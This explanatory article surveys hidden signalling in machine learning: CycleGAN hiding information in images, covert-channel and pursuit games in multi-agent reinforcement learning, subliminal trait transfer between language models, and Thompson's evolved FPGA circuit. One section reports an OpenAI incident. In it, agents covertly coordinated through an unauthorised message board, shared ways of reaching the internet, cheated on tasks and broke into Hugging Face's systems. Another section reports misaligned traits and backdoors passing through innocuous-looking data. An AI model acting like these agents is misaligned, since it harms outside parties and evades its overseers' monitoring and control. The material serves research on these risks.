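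Adding noise cannot show that the pattern is a code, because a fragile network might also produce nonsense when its input changes. Chu and colleagues therefore ran another test. They added a tree to a grass field in one copy of a photograph and a tree in a different place in a second copy. F produced a slightly different map for each copy. They subtracted the original photograph's map from each of these maps, which left two faint patterns, then added both patterns to the original map and gave the result to G. The reconstructed photograph contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts, although F had never received a photograph with both.

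The test suggests that, for small changes, G treats the patterns as separate instructions and adds up their effects:

G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + (effect of Δ′) + (effect of Δ″)

However, the same pattern could produce different results depending on the image around it. When the researchers added the pattern for a tree to a completely different map, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced artefacts. The pattern also spread far beyond the tree's position, though G could still draw the tree when the researchers removed the distant part.

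### Training as a cooperative attack

Chu and colleagues explained the behaviour by comparing it with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network produce a chosen output. They picked a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map, then searched for a small change to the map that would make G produce the target, minimising ‖G(y) − x\*‖, where y was the altered map. They could start from virtually any map. The altered map looked the same as the original, but G turned it into the target photograph.

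The cyclic consistency loss has nearly the same form, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, so reducing it trains F to produce inputs that make G output a particular photograph. In an ordinary attack, the target network stays fixed or, if its owners are defending it, becomes harder to fool. In CycleGAN, the same loss also trains G to respond to the hidden pattern. Chu and colleagues found that a convincing attack needed smaller changes to the input as training went on, as expected if G was becoming more sensitive. They contrasted this with earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another type of image-generating network, where researchers had needed noticeable changes.

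The pattern is a signal in the biological sense used for the robots, because training favoured it for its effect on a receiver. Sender and receiver developed the code together, as the cloned robots had with their lights. Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat", but the loss measured only whether the photograph was recovered. It had no term that rewarded F for storing the information in the visible content of the map, as they had hoped it would.

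### Remedies and what later work found

Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to each map, besides red, green and blue. F could store the roof colours there, reducing the need to alter the visible picture. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) describes a system based on a similar idea. Its translators take in an image and a set of additional variables, and output an image and a set of variables. One map can then correspond to many photographs, depending on the values of the variables.

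They also suggested preventing the network from hiding information, hoping it would learn more meaningful translations. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tried two ways to do this in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*. They worked partly with street scenes from a video game, which the network had to convert into diagrams with one colour for each type of object. In one example, CycleGAN wrongly coloured a car as part building and part tree but still reconstructed the car perfectly, so the cyclic consistency loss did not discourage the mistake as it should have.

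Their simpler defence adds random noise to the translated image during training, before the second translator receives it. The noise destroys a faint code, so relying on one increases the translators' error. The other defence adds a discriminator that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to tell which is which. Normal discriminators are poor at detecting the hidden code because they never receive a real and a generated image of the same scene.

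To estimate how much a network was hiding, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced every colour in the diagram with the nearest one from the official palette and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Replacing the colours removes faint variation but keeps the visible content. The table gives the results for the street scenes, including results for two other translation systems, UNIT and MUNIT. The original MUNIT had no explicit cyclic consistency loss, so the researchers added one.

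| System | Accuracy of the diagrams | Loss of reconstruction quality after removing faint variation | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 446.9 |
| CycleGAN with noise in training | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94.2 |
| CycleGAN with extra discriminator | 0.237 | 11.4 | 212.6 |
| UNIT | 0.075 | 6.4 | 361.5 |
| MUNIT with added loss | 0.126 | 2.5 | 245.0 |

Both defences greatly reduced the hiding, but the diagrams became only slightly more accurate. A system trained on matched pairs reached 0.404. Chu and colleagues had hoped that a network unable to hide information would learn much better translations, and these results support that only modestly. The defended versions also gave the cyclic consistency loss a smaller weight, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the defences. However, Bashkirova and colleagues report that ordinary CycleGAN translated unreliably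 with smaller weights, so the weights alone probably do not explain the improvement.

The measures also give conflicting results. UNIT lost little quality when the researchers removed the faint variation, which would suggest that it hid little information, but it was almost as sensitive to noise as CycleGAN and its diagrams were much worse. A low score in the third column can mean either that a system hid little information or that its reconstructions were poor to begin with.

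Their most unexpected result came from a task with no missing information, in which the network had to replace one computer-generated actor with another while keeping the pose, lighting and background the same. Each image had only one correct counterpart, but CycleGAN still produced translations highly sensitive to noise. Training with noise reduced this sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. The mismatch between photographs and maps makes hiding information necessary for a perfect score, but a network may also hide information when it could solve the task without doing so. A plausible reason is that a faint code is easier to learn than the correct translation.

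Others have removed the hidden code with filters. CycleGAN can generate microscope images of cell nuclei from simple outlines, and these images can be used to train other programs to find nuclei. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses a filter to remove the finest variation from the generated images, which improved the programs' performance on two public datasets.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, used the hidden information to try to stop image translators from adding features that have no counterpart in the source image. If many of the maps in the training data contain place names, a translator tends to add names to every map, because the discriminator tends to reject maps without them. An aerial photograph contains no names to copy, so the added names are made up. In medical images the same tendency can add tumours to scans of healthy brains.

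When an ordinary CycleGAN turns a map with names into a photograph and back, it hides the names in the photograph. StegoGAN adds a network that separates this information inside the translator, before it reaches the image, and passes it along another route. Added noise destroys anything still hidden in the photograph. During training, the translator that draws maps receives the separated information from real maps, so it can produce maps that pass the discriminator without inventing names. After training, it draws maps without this information.

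Wu and colleagues trained StegoGAN on data in which 60% of the target scans showed tumours, then tested it on scans of healthy brains, so any tumour in the output was false. A separate tumour detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's images and 1.1 in StegoGAN's. On maps, StegoGAN added no false motorways, whatever share of the training maps contained motorways. Users still have to decide how much counts as information without a counterpart, because any two collections of images differ in some details.

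### A message for one listener only

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a covert communication game that rewarded concealment from the start. One agent, Alice, has to send a message to another, Bob, while a third, Eve, sees everything Alice transmits and also tries to work out the message. Alice and Bob gain reward when Bob is right and lose it when Eve is right. At the start of each episode, Alice and Bob also receive a random key that Eve cannot see. The designers expected Alice to use the key to scramble the message and Bob to use it to unscramble it.

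The game is difficult because all three agents learn at once, so a strategy that worked earlier may fail as the other agents change their behaviour. Lowe and colleagues addressed this with a method called MADDPG. During training, each agent has a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all the agents. In play, each agent uses only its own observations. The researchers compared MADDPG with an older method that trained each agent separately. Bob understood Alice's messages better than Eve did under both methods, but his success rate relative to Eve's was 52.4% with MADDPG and 25.1% with the older method. Only with MADDPG did Alice learn to encode her messages so that Eve did little better than guess at random.

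A later comparison showed how much such results depend on the eavesdropper's progress. Ryu, Shin and Park (2021), in *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the eavesdropper with MADDPG and the two allies with several different methods. Under two of these methods, the allies did well early on only because the eavesdropper was still weak, and they lost reward as it improved.

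Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, found allies that did not rely on the key. They were studying experience replay, a common technique in which agents store past episodes and learn from them repeatedly. A speaker's code changes during training, so a listener that learns from old episodes is partly learning a code the speaker no longer uses. Their correction replaces each stored message with the one the speaker would send now in the same situation.

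As expected, the correction helped whichever side used it. The allies scored higher when they alone had it and lower when the adversary alone had it. But allies with the correction averaged more than 0.5, which is higher than secrecy could explain. The reward reached its maximum of 1 when the listener was always right and the adversary always wrong. A perfect code would leave the adversary guessing at random, and the allies would then average 0.5. The adversary must therefore have been wrong more often than if it had guessed.

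For example, suppose there are only two possible messages, and the adversary has learned that symbol 1 stands for the first and symbol 2 for the second. If the speaker swaps the symbols and the listener adjusts first, the adversary gets every message wrong until it catches up, and then the allies can swap again. The correction let the allies adapt faster than the adversary, which was still learning from outdated messages. Ahilan and Dayan found that the allies ignored the key and exploited regularities in the adversary's behaviour, choosing messages that misled it while still informing the listener.

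The researchers removed the key to confirm that it was unnecessary. When neither side had the correction, the allies' reward fell to zero, as expected when the listener and the adversary receive the same information and learn equally fast. When only the allies had the correction, they still did very well, and the adversary still did worse than chance.

This strategy is an exploit because it depends on a difference in learning speed that the experimenters had introduced for another purpose. Its secrecy is also temporary, because without the key the listener knows nothing that the adversary does not. An adversary with enough time to study a fixed version of the code could learn to read it just as well. The reward alone would not have revealed this weakness, since the strategy's reward was higher than the reward for perfect encryption.

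The messages also meet the definition of deception in Mitri's thesis, though the robots' lights probably did not. The adversary would have done better by ignoring the messages and guessing than by using them. The designers had rewarded the allies for the adversary's errors, which encouraged misdirection as well as secrecy, perhaps unintentionally.

Agents do not always learn to hide information when they have a reason to. *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes simulated predators that learned to send each other messages while hunting. With a private channel, they performed about as well as predators that could observe everything. When the prey could overhear them, the predators still developed a working code, but their performance declined significantly because the prey could anticipate their actions. The predators were rewarded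 for getting close to the prey, so being understood reduced their reward indirectly, but it carried no separate penalty. The study leaves encryption to future work.

### Pursuers that responded to each other's movements

Agents can hide or reveal information through movement alone. Lowe and colleagues also trained a team to reach a target landmark while an adversary that was not told which landmark was the target tried to follow. As in the covert communication game, the reward favored concealment, because the team lost reward when the adversary came close to the target. With two landmarks, the agents learned to spread out and cover both about 94% of the time, so their positions did not reveal the target.

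In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022), three pursuers chased one evader across a square where an agent leaving on one side reappeared on the opposite side. The pursuers received 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 points for every step without one, with no reward for concealment or communication. They had no channel for messages, but each could see the others' positions. The evader followed a fixed rule of running towards the widest gap between the pursuers.

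Slow pursuers with random starting behaviour would almost never catch the evader and so would have nothing to learn from. Grupen and colleagues first made them 20% faster than the evader and had them run straight at it, then gradually reduced their speed. Pursuers trained this way could still catch the evader at half its speed. Three other strategies failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80% of the evader's: running straight at the evader, following a hand-written rule for encircling it, and using the same training but without letting the pursuers see their teammates.

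To measure how much the pursuers influenced each other, the researchers compared one pursuer's action a with another's action b at the next step. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other:

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that actions a and b occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs of actions. If the pursuers act independently, the result is 0. If each had only two equally likely moves and the second always copied the first, the result would be 1 bit.

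The trained pursuers averaged up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other strategies. In the two-move example, these figures would correspond to the second pursuer copying the first about 84% and 72% of the time. The influence increased as the pursuers became slower and needed more coordination. Steps with unusually high influence also became more common, rising from 10–15% of all steps to nearly 30%.

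Mutual information can be misleading, though, because two agents may act in related ways without responding to each other. Grupen and colleagues saw this in their own data. Pursuers designed to run at the evader and ignore their teammates still scored slightly higher at low speeds. The three had accidentally formed a triangle, and all of them followed the evader as it zigzagged inside. The researchers call this "phantom coordination", and it could also account for some of the 0.375 bits.

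The pursuers that could not see their teammates provide better evidence. They settled into fixed roles, each approaching from the same angle every time, which worked only while they were fast enough. The successful pursuers also had preferred angles but adjusted them during the chase. Since the two groups had the same training and differed in what they could see, the information in the teammates' positions probably explains the difference between them.

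Grupen and colleagues call this information an implicit signal, but it may be only a cue, because teammates can learn from a pursuer's position whether or not training favoured that position for the information it gives. The pursuers sometimes moved away from the evader to keep their formation. This could have helped their teammates judge where to go, but it could equally have helped by closing a gap through which the evader would have escaped.

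## Language models that pass on information in ordinary-looking output

A language model's text can accidentally carry information. The model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a number) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that its network calculates. The same network produces the model's other habits, so a preference for an animal can slightly change which numbers the model writes. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that another model trained on those numbers can acquire the preference. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

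Subliminal learning happens during training, which changes the student's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Models can also influence each other while their weights stay fixed, because each responds to what the others have written. Finally, a model may hide a message because someone told it to, which is unsurprising for a system trained to follow instructions.

### Owls in lists of numbers

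Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers first give a model, called the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions) saying that it loves a certain animal. They ask the teacher to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, by training it further on the small dataset of remaining answers. The student is usually a fresh copy of the same model and never receives the teacher's system prompt. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

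Cloud and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the filter had removed between 23% and 38% of the number data. Each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

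The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it behaved in harmful ways its developers would not want. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from the student's reply to a user who was fed up with their husband.

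Two results count against the possibility that the numbers referred to the trait in some way that the filter missed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites a control in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within the answers, which eliminated the effect. The trait also passed mainly between copies of the same model, but if the numbers had contained an ordinary reference to owls, a different model should have been able to pick it up too.

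The pattern in the numbers is a cue, in the sense used for the robots, because nobody trained the teacher to influence a student. CycleGAN's training, by contrast, had shaped its faint patterns for the network that read them.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights. As Chauhan and Shah (2026) summarise it in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average.

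A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the idea. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model's tendency to answer "owl" is a + b, and the number it writes is 3a − b. Training the teacher to favour owls raises each weight to 0.1 and, as a side effect, changes its number from 0 to 0.2.

The student also starts with both weights at 0, and learns only to write 0.2. A training step changes each weight by the step size (0.1) times the error (0.2) times the weight's influence on the number, so a rises by 0.06 and b falls by 0.02. The student's tendency to answer "owl" therefore rises from 0 to 0.04, although its training data contained only a number.

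For a student that minimises squared error, the general form is

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here Δ_T and Δ_S are the changes in the teacher's and the student's weights, η is the student's step size, and J is how strongly each weight affects the output. J appears twice, first when the teacher's new weights change its output and again when training on that output changes the student's weights. Because J is the same both times, the result is a square and cannot be negative. A student that starts with different weights has a different J. If its number were −3a + b, learning to write 0.2 would lower its tendency to answer "owl" by 0.04.

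The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined longer training in a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student received only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

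At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction the student's weights moved with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But the similarity was positive in 78% of steps, and the small gains added up. When the researchers removed the helpful component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

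*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which accuracy was 75% with shared starting weights and about 10% with different ones. In another, Chauhan and Shah kept the starting weights the same but trained the teacher in larger steps, which moved its weights further from where they started. At the largest step size that still produced a good teacher, the teacher recognised 95% of digits, but its student did no better than chance.

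### Replications and limits

Researchers can no longer fine-tune the GPT-4 models that Cloud and colleagues used, so later work relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) supports the original claims, but also reports that the effect varied between traits and tasks and that one model showed almost none.

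Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one student's answers with the default prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

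LoRA is not essential, though. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also tested how similar the teacher and student need to be, using versions of Pythia that differed in their random initial weights or in the order of their original training data. The table shows how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and by how much their preference typically exceeded the matched control's.

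| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared start therefore helps a great deal but is not necessary. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that transfer occurs under certain conditions but does not rule it out under others.

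Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each one occurred. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. In some models, much of the information therefore lies in how often the teacher produces each number, although the shuffling control had suggested otherwise for the original models.

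The effect may not require a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers but left selected numbers out of the training score. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds, which suggests that the effect depends on accidental connections inside each network.

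Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* how such connections could transmit a preference. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the network's internal activity. They found that telling a teacher to love cats had much the same effect as adding one of these vectors, and that the student learned a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's preferences, and preferences for those animals did not transfer to students either. A vector from one model is also of little use in another because models represent animals differently.

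This account may be incomplete. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors (behaviours triggered by a particular input) can transfer, and suggests that a steering vector cannot reproduce all of this transfer.

A student may also acquire something other than the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favoured emerald could make a student more likely to answer "green" than "emerald". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that training on numbers changed how students represented images. In 53 of 56 students, representations of unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about as large when the teacher was told in its prompt that it hated the trait, but students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite in the sampled answers.

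Ordinary questions can miss a trait that a model has acquired. Vo and colleagues trained three chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on lists of numbers from its predecessor. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%, whereas the original model never did in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the shift towards owls. The rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for producing many usable lists.

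### Agents that exchanged numbers in games

The students' weights had to change before they acquired a trait. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, asked whether models with fixed weights could coordinate through numbers that had no agreed meaning. They used pairs of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in four games, in which each agent chose to cooperate or defect:

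- In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better for the individual, although both do better if both cooperate.
- In snowdrift, the best choice is the opposite of the other agent's.
- In the stag hunt, cooperation is the best choice only if the other agent cooperates too.
- In harmony, cooperation is always best.

The experiment had eight conditions. In one, the agents exchanged no messages, and in another they wrote to each other in English. In two more, the researchers told them to communicate using exactly ten numbers, either decimal or hexadecimal (a notation that also uses the letters A to F). The other four were controls in which the agents either produced ten numbers for no stated purpose or received random numbers from an outside program, again in decimal or hexadecimal. The researchers also instructed each agent to be cooperative or selfish. They ran 50 single-round games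 and 20 ten-round games for each pairing and condition.

The decimal messages were far from random. On a scale where 1 means that every number is equally common, they scored between 0.39 and 0.54 in single-round games, compared with about 0.96 for numbers without a stated purpose. The agents often reused values from the payoff table. In the harmony game, 65% of the numbers they sent were 5, the highest payoff. But the score measures only how repetitive the messages were, not whether they told the other agent anything.

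The effect on behaviour was small and inconsistent. In single-round stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, both decimal messages and English reduced cooperation between a cooperative and a selfish agent. English increased cooperation between two selfish agents in the prisoner's dilemma, but decimal messages did not. By the last round of the longer versions of both games, mixed pairs cooperated most when they used English.

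Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation changed from round to round when agents sent English messages, decimal messages or none. The correlation with the English games was 0.49 for decimal messages and 0.44 for silence, so the decimal messages made little difference. They found no effect of communication in single-round snowdrift, but the payoffs they give for that game make one choice better whatever the other agent does, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Unless those payoffs are a printing error, the result does not apply to snowdrift.

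The study provides little evidence of spontaneous secret communication, since the messages became strongly patterned only when the researchers told the agents to communicate. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some newer models develop private meanings in permitted messages through repeated interaction, without such an instruction.

### The message board at OpenAI

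In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to agents that had found a way to communicate while working on separate tasks.

Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments. But the agents could install software from a shared internal service, and they discovered they could leave messages there. On May 12, during training, one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Agents came to use the service as a message board, where they also shared ways of reaching the internet. In early July their activity made the service fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, but within days the agents had created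 another.

The agents wrote in abbreviated English, so the board was hidden only because few people looked there. They communicated partly through the shared service, which its designers had not meant for conversations.

OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which models learn to delegate work and communicate through an approved tool. Often an agent first left a note to aid its own memory, then other agents found it and began leaving deliberate messages in the same place to collaborate. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training may have reinforced it, but an increase during one run does not establish the cause.

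During the tests, the agents influenced each other through what they wrote. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

The tests also gave the agents reasons to persist. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the required answer by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, so they kept looking for a solution on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

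OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams saw activity on the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced an alert on June 27 to the board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not used them on these tests. It concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

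OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests models of similar or greater capability with access to tools. It is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop when a task appears impossible.

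## A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to rewire a small corner of a chip until it could tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit, described in his paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), relied on the physical properties of the silicon. It had no clock and needed only 32 of the 100 units available to it. Some of the 32 had no wire leading to the output, yet the circuit worked less well without them.

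The circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, and by 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained all but one step of its operation. People retelling the story often say, incorrectly, that it worked at only one temperature and that nobody ever found out how.

### Evolution on a real chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user can change after manufacture. It contains a grid of small units called cells and a memory that stores a string of bits. The bits determine what each cell computes and where it gets its inputs, so loading a different string produces a different circuit on the same chip. Taubes (1998) explains in *Evolving A Conscious Machine* that companies use FPGAs in early versions of their products because they can correct a fault without making a new chip.

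Thompson (1995) had pointed out that the string in this memory can serve as a genome. A program can score each string by simulating the circuit it describes, or by loading it onto a real chip and measuring the output. The second method is called intrinsic hardware evolution. A real chip is subject to physical effects that a simulation leaves out unless they are programmed in.

Thompson chose the real chip because he wanted evolution to use those effects, which engineers normally avoid. The transistors in a logic gate amplify so strongly that the gate's output voltage usually ends up at one of two extremes, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. On the way, it passes through every voltage in between. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, keeps those intermediate voltages from causing trouble by giving every part of the circuit time to settle before the next step. Thompson provided no clock. He also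 let signals loop back through the cells in any pattern, which standard digital design permits only under strict rules.

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, with 4,096 cells in a square grid. Its internal connections ran in one direction only, so random circuits were safe to load because no string of bits could join two outputs together and damage the chip. Evolution controlled a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output in fixed positions. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute any logical function of two inputs, or use one input to choose between two others. It could also pass a neighbour's signal straight across. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so the genome had 1,800 bits and about 10⁵⁴² possible values.

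### A task that looked impossible

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, electrical signals that switch abruptly between high and low. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson's circuit had to tell the tones apart using only the chip's cells, each of which passes a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. It had no clock, which would have made the task trivial, since a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the tone and the slower tone has ten times as many. It also had no resistor and capacitor outside the chip, which would have worked too because they take a known time to charge.

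Even a chain of all 100 cells would therefore delay a signal by less than half a microsecond. The 10 kHz tone stays high for 50 microseconds at a time and the 1 kHz tone for 500, so a signal entering the chain would leave it long before either pulse ended. Cells in a ring can oscillate and act as a clock, but Davidson (1997) reports in *Creatures from primordial silicon* that Thompson thought a suitable ring would need far more than 100 cells. According to Thompson, many people expected the experiment to fail.

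The first population consisted of 50 random strings. To score one, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If iₜ is the integrator's reading for tone t, the fitness function was

fitness = 1/10 · | k₁ · (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz tones) |

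with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. A circuit scored well if its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Because of the absolute value, it did not matter which tone produced the higher voltage.

The odd-looking constants, which differ by only 0.7%, prevent an exploit. If a circuit merely copies its input to its output, the output is high half the time for either tone, so the circuit should score zero. However, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with equal constants this useless circuit got a small score, and evolution got stuck on it. Thompson adjusted the constants until copying scored zero.

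He had also learned from earlier failures that the score had to reward very small improvements. In those experiments, the score had depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1, so evolution had no small improvements to select at the start. Under the new function, a circuit earned some credit even if one tone raised its average output by a fraction of a volt.

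The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It produced the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the best string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Parents recombined with a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. At five seconds per test, a generation took about four minutes, and 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

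### From copying the input to telling the tones apart

An oscilloscope attached to the output displayed its voltage as a moving line throughout. The table shows how the best circuit behaved at several points.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts | Constant 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
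| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with irregular waveforms | Mostly low, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 volts, with rare spikes | 5 volts, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 to 5,000 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task, and the best scored above zero only because of noise in the measurement. By generation 220, the output wavered slightly when it was high, at a frequency faster than the cells could switch between 0 and 1. This was a sign that the chip was not behaving digitally. The waveforms at generation 2,550 would have seemed absurd to a digital designer, and Thompson comments that "the gates are not being used to 'do' logic".

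At generation 1,100 the circuit responded neatly to the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 1,400 a messier, higher-scoring circuit that responded to both tones had replaced it. By generation 2,800 the output had also reversed, so that the 10 kHz tone now produced the high voltage. The fitness function allowed this because it used an absolute value, which let either tone be the one that produced the high voltage. Thompson recommends allowing such alternatives in general, because a search finds a solution more easily when more solutions exist.

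The rare spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson ran evolution for roughly another thousand generations without seeing any change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly when the tone changed, with no visible delay.

### Thirty-two cells, some with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output. He assumed that any input to a cell could affect it, even one that its logical function didn't use, because nobody knew how the cells behaved in loops without a clock. About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output.

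He then clamped cells, fixing their computed output at 0 or 1, to find the largest set that the circuit could do without. A program clamped a cell at random and ran a longer test than those used during evolution. If the circuit's fitness fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and went on to the next one.

This procedure was unreliable in the top left corner. Clamping one cell there lowered the fitness too little for the test to detect, but once the program had clamped several, the combined loss was obvious. Thompson judged these cells himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp.

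In the end he could clamp 68 of the 100 cells at once without affecting the behaviour. The remaining 32 included cells that the first step had ruled out because no path led from them to the output. Clamping one of these cells in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one in the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its computed output. Two working connections to other cells passed through it.

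Thompson concluded that these cells must influence their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He suggested the power supply, which all the cells share, or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one component induces a voltage in another nearby. Chip designers try to keep such coupling from affecting their circuits. Taubes reports that Thompson considered electromagnetic coupling the most likely explanation, but also thought the cells might interact through the underlying silicon.

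Later retellings often mention 37 cells, probably because Davidson wrote that 32 were essential and that "a further five" had no path to the output. In Thompson's paper, the unconnected cells are among the 32. Davidson also wrote that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected the five, but the paper reports severe disruption for only one of the cells.

The small number of cells impressed people as much as the unconnected cells did. Thompson told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many, or a clock. The task is easy with a clock, so the comparison applies only under restrictions that no ordinary designer would accept. In the paper, Thompson is more cautious and concedes that a "genius designer" might disprove such claims.

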